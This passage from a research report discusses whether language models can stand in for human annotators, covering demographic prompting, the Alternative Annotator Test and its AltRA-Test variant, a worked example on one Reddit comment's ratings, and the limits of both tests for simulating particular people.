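Demographics still brought only small, mostly insignificant gains on the hate speech comments, which had 18 attributes per rater, and on the safety conversations, which had five. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey that includes political questions, where party affiliation helped a lot. The rater's own ratings improved predictions significantly on all four larger datasets. These results are much like those of the Llama 3 experiment, even though they come from a different model, a more sensitive score and several draws of test raters.

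On the safety conversations, Sorensen and colleagues also sorted the raters into just two types by their values, which kept 60% of the useful information that the model got from each rater's own example ratings. Many of the differences between these raters are therefore quite simple, but a rater's type can't be predicted from demographics, so assigning a new rater to one takes a few of that person's ratings.

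### Testing a model against human annotators

Somebody who wants to replace annotators with a model needs a way to decide whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that compares the model with at least three people, usually on 50 to 100 texts:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, measure how well that person's label agrees with the other annotators' labels, and do the same for the model's label.
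2. Count how often the model agrees with the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model, and is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
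4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompting.

The Reddit comment from the start of this report shows what the comparison rewards. Its eight ratings were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Suppose a model predicts their mean, 2.5. The table gives the typical distance (root mean square) from the other seven ratings:

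| Annotator left out | Model's distance from the others | Annotator's distance from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated 1 | 1.18 | 2.07 |
| Rated 2 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Rated 3 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Rated 5 | 0.91 | 2.98 |

The model beats all eight people. This is expected, because Calderon and colleagues prove that predicting the mean rating always does at least as well as every annotator. The same is true of predicting the majority vote when labels have no numerical order. The woman who rated the comment 5 is the easiest to beat, although the model's prediction is furthest from her rating.

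That makes sense if the goal is one good label per text, but it is the wrong test for a simulated annotator meant to represent a particular kind of person, because a model can pass it just by predicting each text's average rating accurately. Calderon and colleagues recommend developing other methods for subjective tasks, and suggest giving more weight to minority opinions if researchers use this one. They also warn that a model that always gives the same answer can pass when one label is very common, and they offer a correction.

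The original test also needs people who have labelled many of the same texts, which rules out most of the large datasets in this report. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by drawing three human labels for each text and replacing one with the model's. The model passes if disagreement among the three labels rises by no more than about 10%. With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In 49 of those, agreement rose, meaning the model was more typical than a typical person. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version, which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much.

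They also ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups in the safety data. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Neither test compares a prediction for one person with that person's own label, so neither can show whether a demographic profile helps. They also provide little evidence about people outside the test. A model can pass the original version by beating two of three annotators, but if those three were a random sample, it might beat anywhere from 9% to 99% of the population they came from. The tests provide no estimate for a group missing from the sample. To check whether a simulated annotator works for new people, researchers would have to hold out many annotators, subtract each text's mean from their labels and from the predictions, and see whether a person's own profile predicts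 the remaining differences better than someone else's.
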